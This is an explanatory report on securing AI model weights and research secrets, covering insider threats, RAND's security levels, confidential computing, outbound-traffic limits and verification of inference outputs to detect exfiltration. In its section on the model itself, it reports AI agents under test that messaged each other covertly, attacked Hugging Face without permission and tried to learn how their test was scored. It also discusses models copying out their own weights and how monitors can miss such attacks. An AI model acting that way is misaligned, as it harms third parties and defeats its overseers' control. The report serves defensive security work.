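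The LLaMA weights leaked without exfiltration. Meta had sent them to the recipients itself, so whoever posted them broke Meta's terms but did not have to take anything out of its systems. The same is true of Miqu. Passing on a company's property against its wishes could reasonably be called theft too, and in that sense there have been at least two thefts. But the narrower sense, taking something out of a developer's systems, is more useful for judging developers' security, because neither leak tested the security of their own servers.

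The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice. An intelligence agency that had the weights would have reason to keep quiet, and a developer that discovered the loss might also keep quiet because it worried about how customers and investors would react. OpenAI told its staff about the hacker who got into its internal messages in 2023, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times.

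If only one in four thefts of model weights ever became public, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret would be about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Nobody knows the real proportion. The public record is still evidence against weights leaking from developers all the time, since criminals would probably sell or post some of them and people would notice. It is much weaker evidence against theft by a careful state that wants the model for its own use.

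### The model itself

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when they broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI named its models as the source.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The models were working as agents, meaning each copy could use tools and take many steps on its own. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

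In this incident, a model used other people's computers without permission, which is different from someone gaining unauthorised access to a model. OpenAI had not decided to release anything, and nobody outside the company received the weights or a way to use them, so it was not a release or a leak either.

It could arguably still be called a release. Developers hold a model back during testing partly to keep its untested abilities away from the public. Hugging Face was subjected to those abilities without having agreed to take part in any test. The weights were still on OpenAI's servers, but that would have mattered little to Hugging Face's staff.

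The July incident is better described as a failure of containment than as a leak, though such a failure can still be very serious. If the weights stay on the developer's systems, the developer can shut the model down and nobody else can restart it. After the weights leak, the developer can't stop others from running the model. Calling both events leaks would hide this difference, which matters most to anyone dealing with the aftermath.

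The choice of word also affects which promises apply. The 2023 pledge on unreleased weights does not cover a model that attacks a third party's servers while its own weights stay in place, but the joint commitment that OpenAI signed in September 2026 does.

A model that can break into another company's servers might also be able to steal itself by copying its own weights to them. Developers would then face an insider that is in constant contact with the weights, can run at any hour and can operate as hundreds of copies at once. Background checks would be no use against it, but limits on what it can access and on how much data can leave the building would work much as they do against a human thief.

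The July incident also exposed a weakness in monitoring, because the victim was the first to notice the attack. In a hacking test, the model is meant to attack things, so an alarm that goes off at every attack is useless. The monitor has to flag attacks on targets outside the test.

### What an insider threat programme does

The 2023 pledge requires an insider threat programme but does not describe one. Such programmes usually combine vetting, logging, separation of duties, and alerts on unusual access.

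Vetting means checking people before giving them access, for instance by confirming their work history and asking about outside jobs and investments. A company also needs to repeat the questions when someone moves to more sensitive work, and to require staff to report outside offers and roles. Ding joined Google in 2019, and prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, when a start-up was trying to recruit him, so a check when he was hired would probably have found nothing.

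Nationality is a poor way to identify likely thieves, even though Ding is Chinese and Alfozan is Saudi. AI companies employ many people from abroad, almost none of whom will ever steal anything. Treating them all as suspects would offend them, drive some of them to competitors, and miss any thief who is American.

Logging means recording who opened which file, when, and from which machine. The logs should be stored where the people they describe cannot edit them. They rarely stop a theft, but they allow the company to reconstruct it. OpenAI could connect the recorder to an employee partly because it had camera footage and a history of his questions about meeting rooms. Logs are still limited by what they measure. A badge reader records which badge came through the door but not who carried it, and someone else allegedly carried Ding's badge through.

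Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. An engineer who wants to copy a checkpoint to another server might need approval from someone on a different team, and the person who manages the logs would have no access to the weights. A thief then needs an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Careless approvers are easier to find than accomplices, especially late at night after a failed training run, when staff are tired. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping requests rare enough that people still read them.

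Alerts compare what people do with what they and their colleagues normally do. They work well against someone who suddenly copies a huge file, but badly against someone who copies a little at a time. The 2024 indictment accused Ding of uploading more than 500 files in just under a year, or about ten a week, which is fewer than many engineers move in a morning. A better system would look for combinations of behaviour, such as confidential files going to a personal account while the employee is abroad. In the OpenAI case, asking about meeting rooms and walking past one are both ordinary, but someone repeatedly doing both with no authority to use the room might have justified asking them why.

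Monitoring software on laptops also misses much of what happens in a building, and it won't detect a microphone hidden behind a television. Companies that discuss their secrets aloud need to search their meeting rooms and control who enters them. This is one reason to prefer the G7 code, which mentions physical security, to the White House text.

Monitoring also harms employees who are not stealing. Suppose two people at a company of 5,000 are copying secrets, and its alerts flag both of them along with 1% of everyone else. Of the 52 people flagged, 50 are innocent, and if the company investigates by reading messages, it reads their private conversations too. If only 100 people can access the weights, the same error rate among those 100 flags about one innocent person. Limiting access therefore protects employees' privacy as well as the model, because the company can reserve its closest monitoring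 for a small group who know it comes with the job.

Monitoring can also silence people the public would want to hear from. An employee who collects documents to show a regulator that the company is hiding a safety problem looks the same to an alert system as one who collects them for a competitor. A company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the employee's management chain review alerts, and by promising not to punish anyone for lawful reports to the authorities. Staff will reasonably wonder whether it would keep that promise if a report were embarrassing.

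Staff trust matters in practice because colleagues are often the first to notice that someone has started behaving oddly, and they are less likely to tell a security team they regard as hostile. Explaining to staff what the company records, and why, would help. It would also give a thief little advantage, since controls such as locked files and second approvals still work on someone who knows about them.

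## Security levels for weights and research secrets

How much security a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack it. Precautions that stop a disgruntled engineer may do little against a foreign intelligence service, but a company worried only about engineers has no reason to pay for more. The 2023 White House pledge did not specify any attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five grades and defines five security levels, each by the attackers a system at that level should stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies.

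### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes a single operation rather than the organisation behind it. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks the easiest targets it can find, and as OC3 when it concentrates on one target.

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|
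| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

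Besides having money, states can intercept communications, give their hackers legal cover and reuse tools they have already built, so an attack that would cost a criminal syndicate millions may cost a state very little extra. An insider has much less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access. RAND puts insiders and syndicates in the same category, OC3, because stopping either costs a company about the same.

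RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer would therefore face an OC5 operation only if a government ranked the developer's model among its few most important targets.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors (methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights) in nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them on real systems. The experts estimated how likely one operation of each grade is to succeed using each vector against an average technology company with basic security. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20%, to 5, a chance of more than 80%, with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points. The table gives one example from each category.

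| Category | Methods | Example | OC1 | OC3 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Finding a software flaw that its maker does not know about | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Planting a hidden way into a security product | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 3 | 5 |
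| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Making a model run code by sending it a prompt | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Training an agent and getting the company to hire them | 1 | 1 | 5 |

RAND counted a method as successful if it got the attacker closer to the weights, and most thefts would need several methods in a row, so a score of 5 does not mean that the attacker has an 80% chance of getting the weights. The scores are also for a single attempt. A method with a 20% chance of working is more likely than not to work at least once in four independent tries.

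The scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion. Experts proposed them, saw drafts and debated them in workshops, and RAND rejected only estimates that known attacks contradicted. The experts agreed much more about attacks by criminals than about attacks by states, which is unsurprising because most of the evidence about state attacks is secret. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

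The scores also date from 2024. RAND flagged seven methods as likely to change very quickly, including all five specific to AI. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, someone with an OC2 budget may already be able to run attacks that needed a syndicate in 2024.

### What each level requires

Each security level is meant to stop the attacker category with the same number, from SL1 for OC1 to SL5 for OC5. The definitions become more cautious at the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by leading states.

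RAND put each defence in the lowest level at which the matching attack becomes feasible, meaning that it scores above 1. Armed break-ins, for instance, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, so defences against them belong in SL4. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and adds measures such as these:

- SL1: Staff need a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone, to use sensitive accounts. The company logs every access to the weights.
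- SL2: Weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops. An outside firm tests the defences by trying to break in, and the company runs a bug bounty.
- SL3: Staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. The company screens people with access again every six months.
- SL4: Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. The company vets its investors as well as its staff.
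- SL5: Except for copies that serve customers, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters without supervision.

From SL3 upwards, a company also needs independent layers of security so that one failure does not expose the weights. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

A company cannot make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another. A state that is kept out of the company's network can still get an agent hired if the company screens applicants poorly.

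The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, 20 people can copy the weights and 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network.

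### One measure against five attackers

Central storage alone can do a lot to limit copies of a model's weights. SL2 forbids researchers from keeping a copy on a laptop to run experiments at home, but untracked copies may still exist on the company's servers. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees cannot make extra copies.

RAND's experts gave amateurs and lone professionals a 20–40% chance of exploiting a less secure copy, criminal syndicates 40–60%, and both grades of state attacker more than 80%. Central storage removes that opportunity as long as everyone follows the rule. What the attackers can do next depends on their other skills:

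- An amateur who steals the laptop from a café gets a laptop and no model.
- A professional hacker who tricks the researcher into revealing a password finds no weights on the laptop, but can try to log in to the servers as the researcher. The physical security key that SL2 requires would probably stop this.
- A criminal syndicate has to attack the servers themselves, perhaps through a software flaw that nobody has reported. An insider who already works on those servers is barely affected.
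- A state agency on a standard operation can bribe an administrator or tamper with equipment before the company buys it.
- A state that has made the model a top priority can do all of this at once, and has years to keep trying.

Central storage also has a drawback, because a strong attacker knows where to concentrate. RAND still considers it critical, since a company cannot monitor or guard copies it does not know about. Alone, it stops only the weakest attackers, but most defences against stronger ones depend on it.

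### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The 2024 report covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier report's method to research secrets. It calls these algorithmic insights, meaning the new techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. It uses the same five grades of attacker, lists 44 attack vectors and defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

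Research secrets can be harder to protect than weights because they can be much smaller. For example, a team might discover that training costs a third less if the model sees its data in a different order. The team can explain this in two sentences, or about 200 characters. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, five billion times as much. Sending a terabyte over a 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours, and the company has a good chance of noticing. An employee can pass on the two sentences over dinner without touching a computer. The company may never find out about the leak, and it cannot undo it if it does.

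Researchers also need to know these secrets to do their work. They can use a model without being able to copy its weights, but they have to know a training method to improve it.

Weak attackers are more dangerous to research secrets than to weights. In the 2024 scores, amateurs and lone professionals had at most a 20% chance of stealing weights through bribery, extortion or any other human-intelligence method. In the later study, participants rated human threats to research secrets as highly feasible for all five grades of attacker. This is probably because an employee who wants to help a thief still has to get the weights out of the building, but can give away a technique just by talking. Many such leaks are accidental, for instance when someone says too much in a conference talk.

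ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying secrets, an insider threat programme and a segmented network. ISL4 and ISL5 may require shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

From ISL2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, which means telling people only the secrets their job requires. If a company has ten important techniques and each researcher knows only two, one spy can take two instead of all ten. But nobody may notice that techniques from different teams would work well together, and teams may repeat each other's failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for insights than for weights.

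To protect its research secrets, a company also needs to secure its weights, which can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. But it can choose different security levels for each, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. This could make sense because a thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and money to train a model with a stolen technique. A rival that already has those might prefer the technique, which could improve every model it trains afterwards.

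### Where leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If this is right, both companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state. SL3 also covers insiders, so the companies may not be fully protected against their own.

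The evidence for the rating is limited. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Without that access, an assessor would struggle to check, for example, how many employees can copy the weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that judging which real systems meet a level is difficult and even controversial.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. These admissions are better evidence than the anonymous rating because the company had no obvious reason to understate its security. Anthropic added that no other leading developer met the standard. That claim is weaker evidence, because Anthropic had more reason to make it and presumably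 has not inspected its competitors' systems.

Harjas (2026) points out in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July, and Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in October. These break-ins are weaker evidence about the rating than they might seem, because RAND's experts already gave even amateurs a 40–60% chance of tricking an employee. The security of the weights depends on the protections between an employee's account and the servers that hold the weights.

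### A draft standard for SL5

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft plan for reaching it, written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the group as about 40 people from across the industry, and by March 2026 its technical side alone had 100. The Task Force wants leading developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

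Under the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside this network hold the weights and run only code the company has tested and approved. The rooms must meet US government rules for classified material, which generally means no windows, and two people with the company's highest clearance must be present at all times. The draft also includes protections for research code and the models' inputs and outputs.

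Such a network would not suit a chatbot with millions of users. The Task Force is mainly thinking of a company that is close to automating AI research and so might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. The company decides which models are capable enough to need SL5, so it could leave out a model that outsiders would want protected.

The draft leaves several difficult questions open. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough to find a state's agents. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on a model. Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand an attack by a state. If they can't, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on physical drives, and a company might be unable to train one model across several sites. The draft does not yet include specific measures against a misaligned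 model that tries to copy itself to outside computers.

The draft standard's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Task Force says this does not imply endorsement of the whole draft. The Task Force also plans to build a prototype data centre with leading developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The page says the technology will be needed within one to two years. On that estimate, some companies could need SL5 before the standard's target date.

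### Should developers aim for SL5?

The case for SL5 rests on four claims: developers cannot get stolen weights back, thieves can strip out a model's safeguards, leading states will try to steal the best models, and the defences take years to build. If all four are true, a developer that waits until it has a model worth an OC5 operation will start building its defences too late. All four are plausible, but critics can accept most of them and still doubt that SL5 is worth the cost.

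**Stolen weights cannot be recalled.** The spread of LLaMA in 2023 leaves little doubt about this. But stolen weights may still lose their value quickly. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites estimates that Chinese AI is 7–10 months behind American AI. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think this is closing the gap. A company might therefore spend heavily to protect a model whose equivalent anyone can download within a year.

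One reply to this objection is that a thief can steal repeatedly. If open models take eight months to catch up with a new model, and a thief needs two months to steal it and get it running, each theft gives the thief a six-month lead over open models. A state that steals every new model could stay close to the frontier permanently. A few months may also matter more if the model can do AI research, because the thief could use it to build the next model. The objection is still a good reason not to put every commercial model behind SL5 defences.

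Thieves can strip out a stolen model's safeguards and run it cheaply. RAND estimated in 2024 that producing about 750 words cost less than half a cent. People already remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so security probably only delays many kinds of misuse, but a delay can be useful. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, its developer can give defenders a few months to fix them before criminals have anything comparable. Lisa Thiergart of the Foresight Institute says the Task Force's work is similarly meant to allow more time for research on keeping AI under control.

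**Leading states will try to steal weights and research secrets.** They have the means, and developers seem to expect an attempt. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and quotes the head of the intelligence company Strider saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in this threat, but OpenAI would have little reason to hire from the CIA if it thought the threat didn't exist.

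It is harder to show that a state would devote one of its few OC5 operations to a model. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that Chinese AI companies are using distillation on American models. This suggests strong demand for American capabilities, but also that some of them can be obtained more cheaply than by theft. Customers cannot distill a model that is available only inside the company, so the incentive to steal is probably greatest for the models SL5 is meant to protect.

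A more basic objection is that no system in use is secure against the strongest states. RAND lists American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches. RAND's experts estimated that an OC5 attacker would have a 60–80% chance of digitally breaking into even a network with no outside connection.

SL5 has eight layers because even an attacker with a 70% chance of getting past each one would get past all eight only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). That figure is optimistic because it assumes the layers fail independently, whereas a bribed administrator might get past several at once. Even so, a developer that aims for SL5 and only reaches SL4 should still stop most of the standard operations that states can run a hundred times a year.

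**The defences take years to build.** This is the best-supported of the four claims. Chip makers need years to add new security features, and a developer that did not ask for them during design cannot add them later. Secure buildings and vetting systems also take a long time to set up.

Critics worry more that strict security will slow research once it is in place. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work would already break the SL3 rules, since they give users full access to the weights. Security could therefore delay safety research too. In the draft standard's enclaves, researchers could not write code and immediately try it on the weights, as many do now.

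The Task Force tries to limit this drawback by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the secure network. It also wants developers to prepare for SL5 now but switch it on only when they need it. That seems right, since the arguments above support being ready for SL5 much more strongly than applying it to today's models. Harjas goes further and argues that American companies should not advance the frontier at all until they can resist state hackers, because a stolen lead gives them no extra time for safety.

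A company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful competitor. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers should be required to do more. A rule covering all American companies would remove this disadvantage among them, but not against foreign ones.

SL5 probably requires government help. RAND expects the national security community to be involved, and Nevo proposes a national effort, which the think tank IFP says could include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Companies lack governments' intelligence about attackers and their experience in vetting people.

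But an agency that helps design a company's defences also learns how to get past them. One of RAND's 38 attack methods is access approved by the company's own leaders, such as an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic. Government-style vetting could also exclude many of the foreign researchers AI companies rely on. Secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to check what the company and the government are doing.

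Some kinds of government help carry less risk. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary security standards for AI developers. This would not give officials access to anything. A developer could also accept background checks and warnings about planned attacks without handing over a copy of the weights, though an agency that paid for much of the security might well ask for one.

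## Keeping weights inside the data centre

In a data centre, training chips produce the weights, a storage system keeps them, and inference servers load them to answer users. Developers can guard all three, but inference servers are the hardest to protect because they must read the weights and also constantly send data to the outside world.

### From training to the inference server

A training run saves a checkpoint every few hours so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A 90-day run that saves every six hours produces 360 checkpoints. If the developer keeps only ten in its central store and deletes the rest, a thief has far fewer files to steal, though the ten still need guarding.

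Developers can also limit access by job function, as the White House pledge requires. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls for each stage of an AI system's life, recommends attaching permissions to roles, so that an engineer who changes teams automatically loses access to the weights. These limits prevent most employees from stealing the weights, but not those whose jobs require access or an outsider who has taken over one of their accounts.

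When two people must approve access to the weights, an attacker can't reach them with just one stolen account. Anthropic uses two-person approval as part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a standard in its safety policy. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published in May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who don't work for a state.

Requiring people to approve requests for the weights doesn't stop an attacker who controls an inference server's software, because the server loads the weights automatically whenever it restarts. Developers therefore also need to control the software. Anthropic's measures include stricter review of changes to its systems and a rule that devices may run only programs on an approved list. However, an approved program can still contain a flaw that lets an attacker in.

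Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. RAND recommends encrypting weights both in storage and as they move between machines, so that a thief who copies the file or taps the cable cannot use them. The drawback is that a key of about 32 bytes is easier to smuggle out than the weights, which may take up a terabyte. Developers can keep the key in a hardware security module, a sealed device that uses keys without revealing them. But this kind of encryption stops protecting the weights when the server decrypts them for use.

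*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing as running a program inside an area of the processor that the rest of the computer cannot read. Before the weights arrive, the hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which software is running there, which is called attestation. The developer's key system checks the proof and releases the decryption key only to approved software. In theory, an administrator who controls the rest of the machine can't read the weights. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring this protection to models that serve the public.

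Current hardware does not keep data fully encrypted during use, because a chip has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that even with confidential computing switched on, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models) keeps the weights unencrypted in its own memory. The hardware restricts who may read that memory, but someone with physical access to the chip might get around the restriction. Jain, Go and Mahajan estimate that confidential computing increases delay by roughly 10–20%, and warn that a single machine without it breaks the protection for a whole group of machines.

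Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 lists further gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and chip makers do not design against physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. The draft proposes that the AI chip itself control what the rest of the machine may read.

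### Limits on outbound traffic

Suppose all of this fails and an attacker controls an inference server. The attacker can read the weights, and the server has a permitted connection to the outside, but a very large file still has to get through it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the principle in its simplest form: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. An outbound traffic limit turns this into a delay that the developer can calculate:

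days to remove a model = weight size / (daily outbound data × share an attacker can use unnoticed)

If a company sends its users 1,000 GB a day, an attacker who could use all of that traffic would need 1,000 / (1,000 × 1) = 1 day to steal a 1 TB (1,000 GB) model. An attacker who could use only 0.5% of it would need 1,000 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days. The table compares this company with one that sends out a tenth as much.

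| Share the attacker can use | 1,000 GB a day | 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | 10 days |
| 1% | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 0.5% | 200 days | 2,000 days |

Cutting either the traffic or the usable share to a tenth therefore multiplies the time needed to copy the weights out by ten, and cutting both multiplies it by a hundred.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as part of its ASL-3 measures, which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights. The company singled out these controls as designed particularly for weights, whereas measures such as two-person approval follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. In a longer report on ASL-3, Anthropic said the first version of its safeguards would almost certainly not be perfect, and it was still dissatisfied with its security in August 2026.

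A software limit on outgoing data can fail if an attacker takes over the machine that enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want SL5 developers to build the limit into hardware around the weight enclaves and set it according to the size of the model. Such a limit works even if nobody notices the attempted theft. To stay under it, the company's staff could send out only the results of an experiment instead of all its data, or remove the model's written reasoning from its answers.

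This approach assumes that a model is much larger than all the answers it sends out. That is probably true of a research model with a few hundred users inside the company. But a popular chatbot's answers may add up to the size of the model every day, as in the example above, so a strict cap would cut off its customers.

One way around this is to compress the answers before they leave, because ordinary text compresses well. If the text shrank to a fifth of its size, the company could lower its cap from 1,000 GB to 200 GB a day, and even an attacker using the whole cap would need five days to take out 1,000 GB. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models, which would only answer questions from a weaker model, within a tight data limit. The weaker model would then write the full reply to the user.

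Slowing a theft is useful if the developer catches the thief before it finishes, or if the model loses its value by then. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 1%, a one-day theft goes unnoticed 99% of the time, and a 200-day theft about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). They estimate that an attacker could compress the weights at least 16-fold with little loss, which would cut 200 days to about 12.

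### Replaying the answers

A developer with many customers can reduce its traffic only so far, so it also needs to reduce the share an attacker can use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by checking the model's answers. A language model's output is unusually predictable for internet traffic, because a developer that knows the question, the model and the random numbers the server used can work out almost exactly what the answer should have been. An answer that differs may contain hidden data.

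The server that passes messages between users and the model records every question and answer. It also records the model version and the seed, a number from which the computer generates all the random numbers for that answer. An isolated verification server replays a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model, using the same seeds. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how likely an uncompromised server would have been to produce it, and the security team investigates if the scores look wrong.

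Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens at once, which typically uses the hardware three to ten times as efficiently. The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If an attacker has tampered with 1% of answers, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one tampered answer, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100. A company that sends out 1,000 GB a day in answers of 2 KB each sends 500 million answers, so 12,460 checks would cover less than 0.003% of them.

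### How a random choice can repeat itself

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and these scores determine the tokens' probabilities. The server then has to choose a token at random according to the probabilities. Many servers use the Gumbel-Max trick, which adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest value of zᵢ / T + gᵢ

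Here zᵢ is the token's logit, and T is the temperature, which makes the output more varied as it increases. The random number gᵢ comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of high values. This distribution ensures that each token is selected exactly as often as its probability requires.

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51 and −0.92, can serve as the scores. If the seed produces 0.10 for "cat" and 0.80 for "dog", adding these to the scores gives −0.41 and −0.12, so the server picks "dog". Most seeds would have produced "cat", but anyone who replays this one gets the same numbers and should also pick "dog". If the recorded answer says "cat", the verifier has found a mismatch.

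Honest servers also produce mismatches, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 both times and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds up to 1,001. A GPU adds a huge quantity of numbers for every token, and the order can depend on how many other requests it is handling. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

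Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation by sending OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. The answers split two ways at about 5% of the points in the text. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, where they controlled the workload, its answers split at only 0.2% of points.

The verifier therefore has to tolerate near ties. It estimates the chance that small errors could have led the model to pick the recorded token, and labels the token "safe" if that chance is above a threshold. Other tokens are labelled "suspicious" if they were among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" if they were not. The researchers added the top-choices check because their score alone gave about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens the worst possible rating.

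### The 0.5% bound

Checking tokens in this way limits how much information an attacker can send without raising suspicion, whatever method they use. Where the verifier would accept only one token, the attacker can hide no information. Where it would accept two, the attacker can hide at most one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Without a verifier, the limit would be about 16 bits per token, because a model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from.

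The researchers tested four open-weight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and let the answers run to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, the verifier limited what an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the maximum, or about 0.08 bits per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer could carry at most 40 bits, enough for five letters of plain text. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

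The slowdown is less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured against an attacker who can use all of the traffic. Such an attacker would turn users' answers into gibberish, and they would complain. If the need to keep answers readable already limited the attacker to a tenth of the traffic, the verifier would slow the theft by a factor of about 20. The estimate of 200 days doesn't depend on this comparison.

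The paper gives its main result for "1000Gb" of traffic a day. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but the researchers almost certainly meant gigabytes, because elsewhere the paper assumes 1 TB a day. Its estimate of about one day also works only with gigabytes. A thousand gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so an attacker would need eight days to send 1 TB, even using all of the traffic.

The paper also gives inconsistent rates of false positives, the honest tokens that the verifier wrongly flags. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², which is 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is 0.01%. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper's charts show the rate in percent. At 1%, about 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token. At 0.01%, about 5% would, which would still mean frequent false alarms for a team that treated every flagged token as an attack.

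### False alarms and slow leaks

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that false alarms really are a problem. They built a version of the scheme that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token and tested it on simulated streams of 250 answers. The alarm went off in nearly every harmless stream and missed every attacker who did not know the seed. This was only one possible version, because Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the scores of different tokens.

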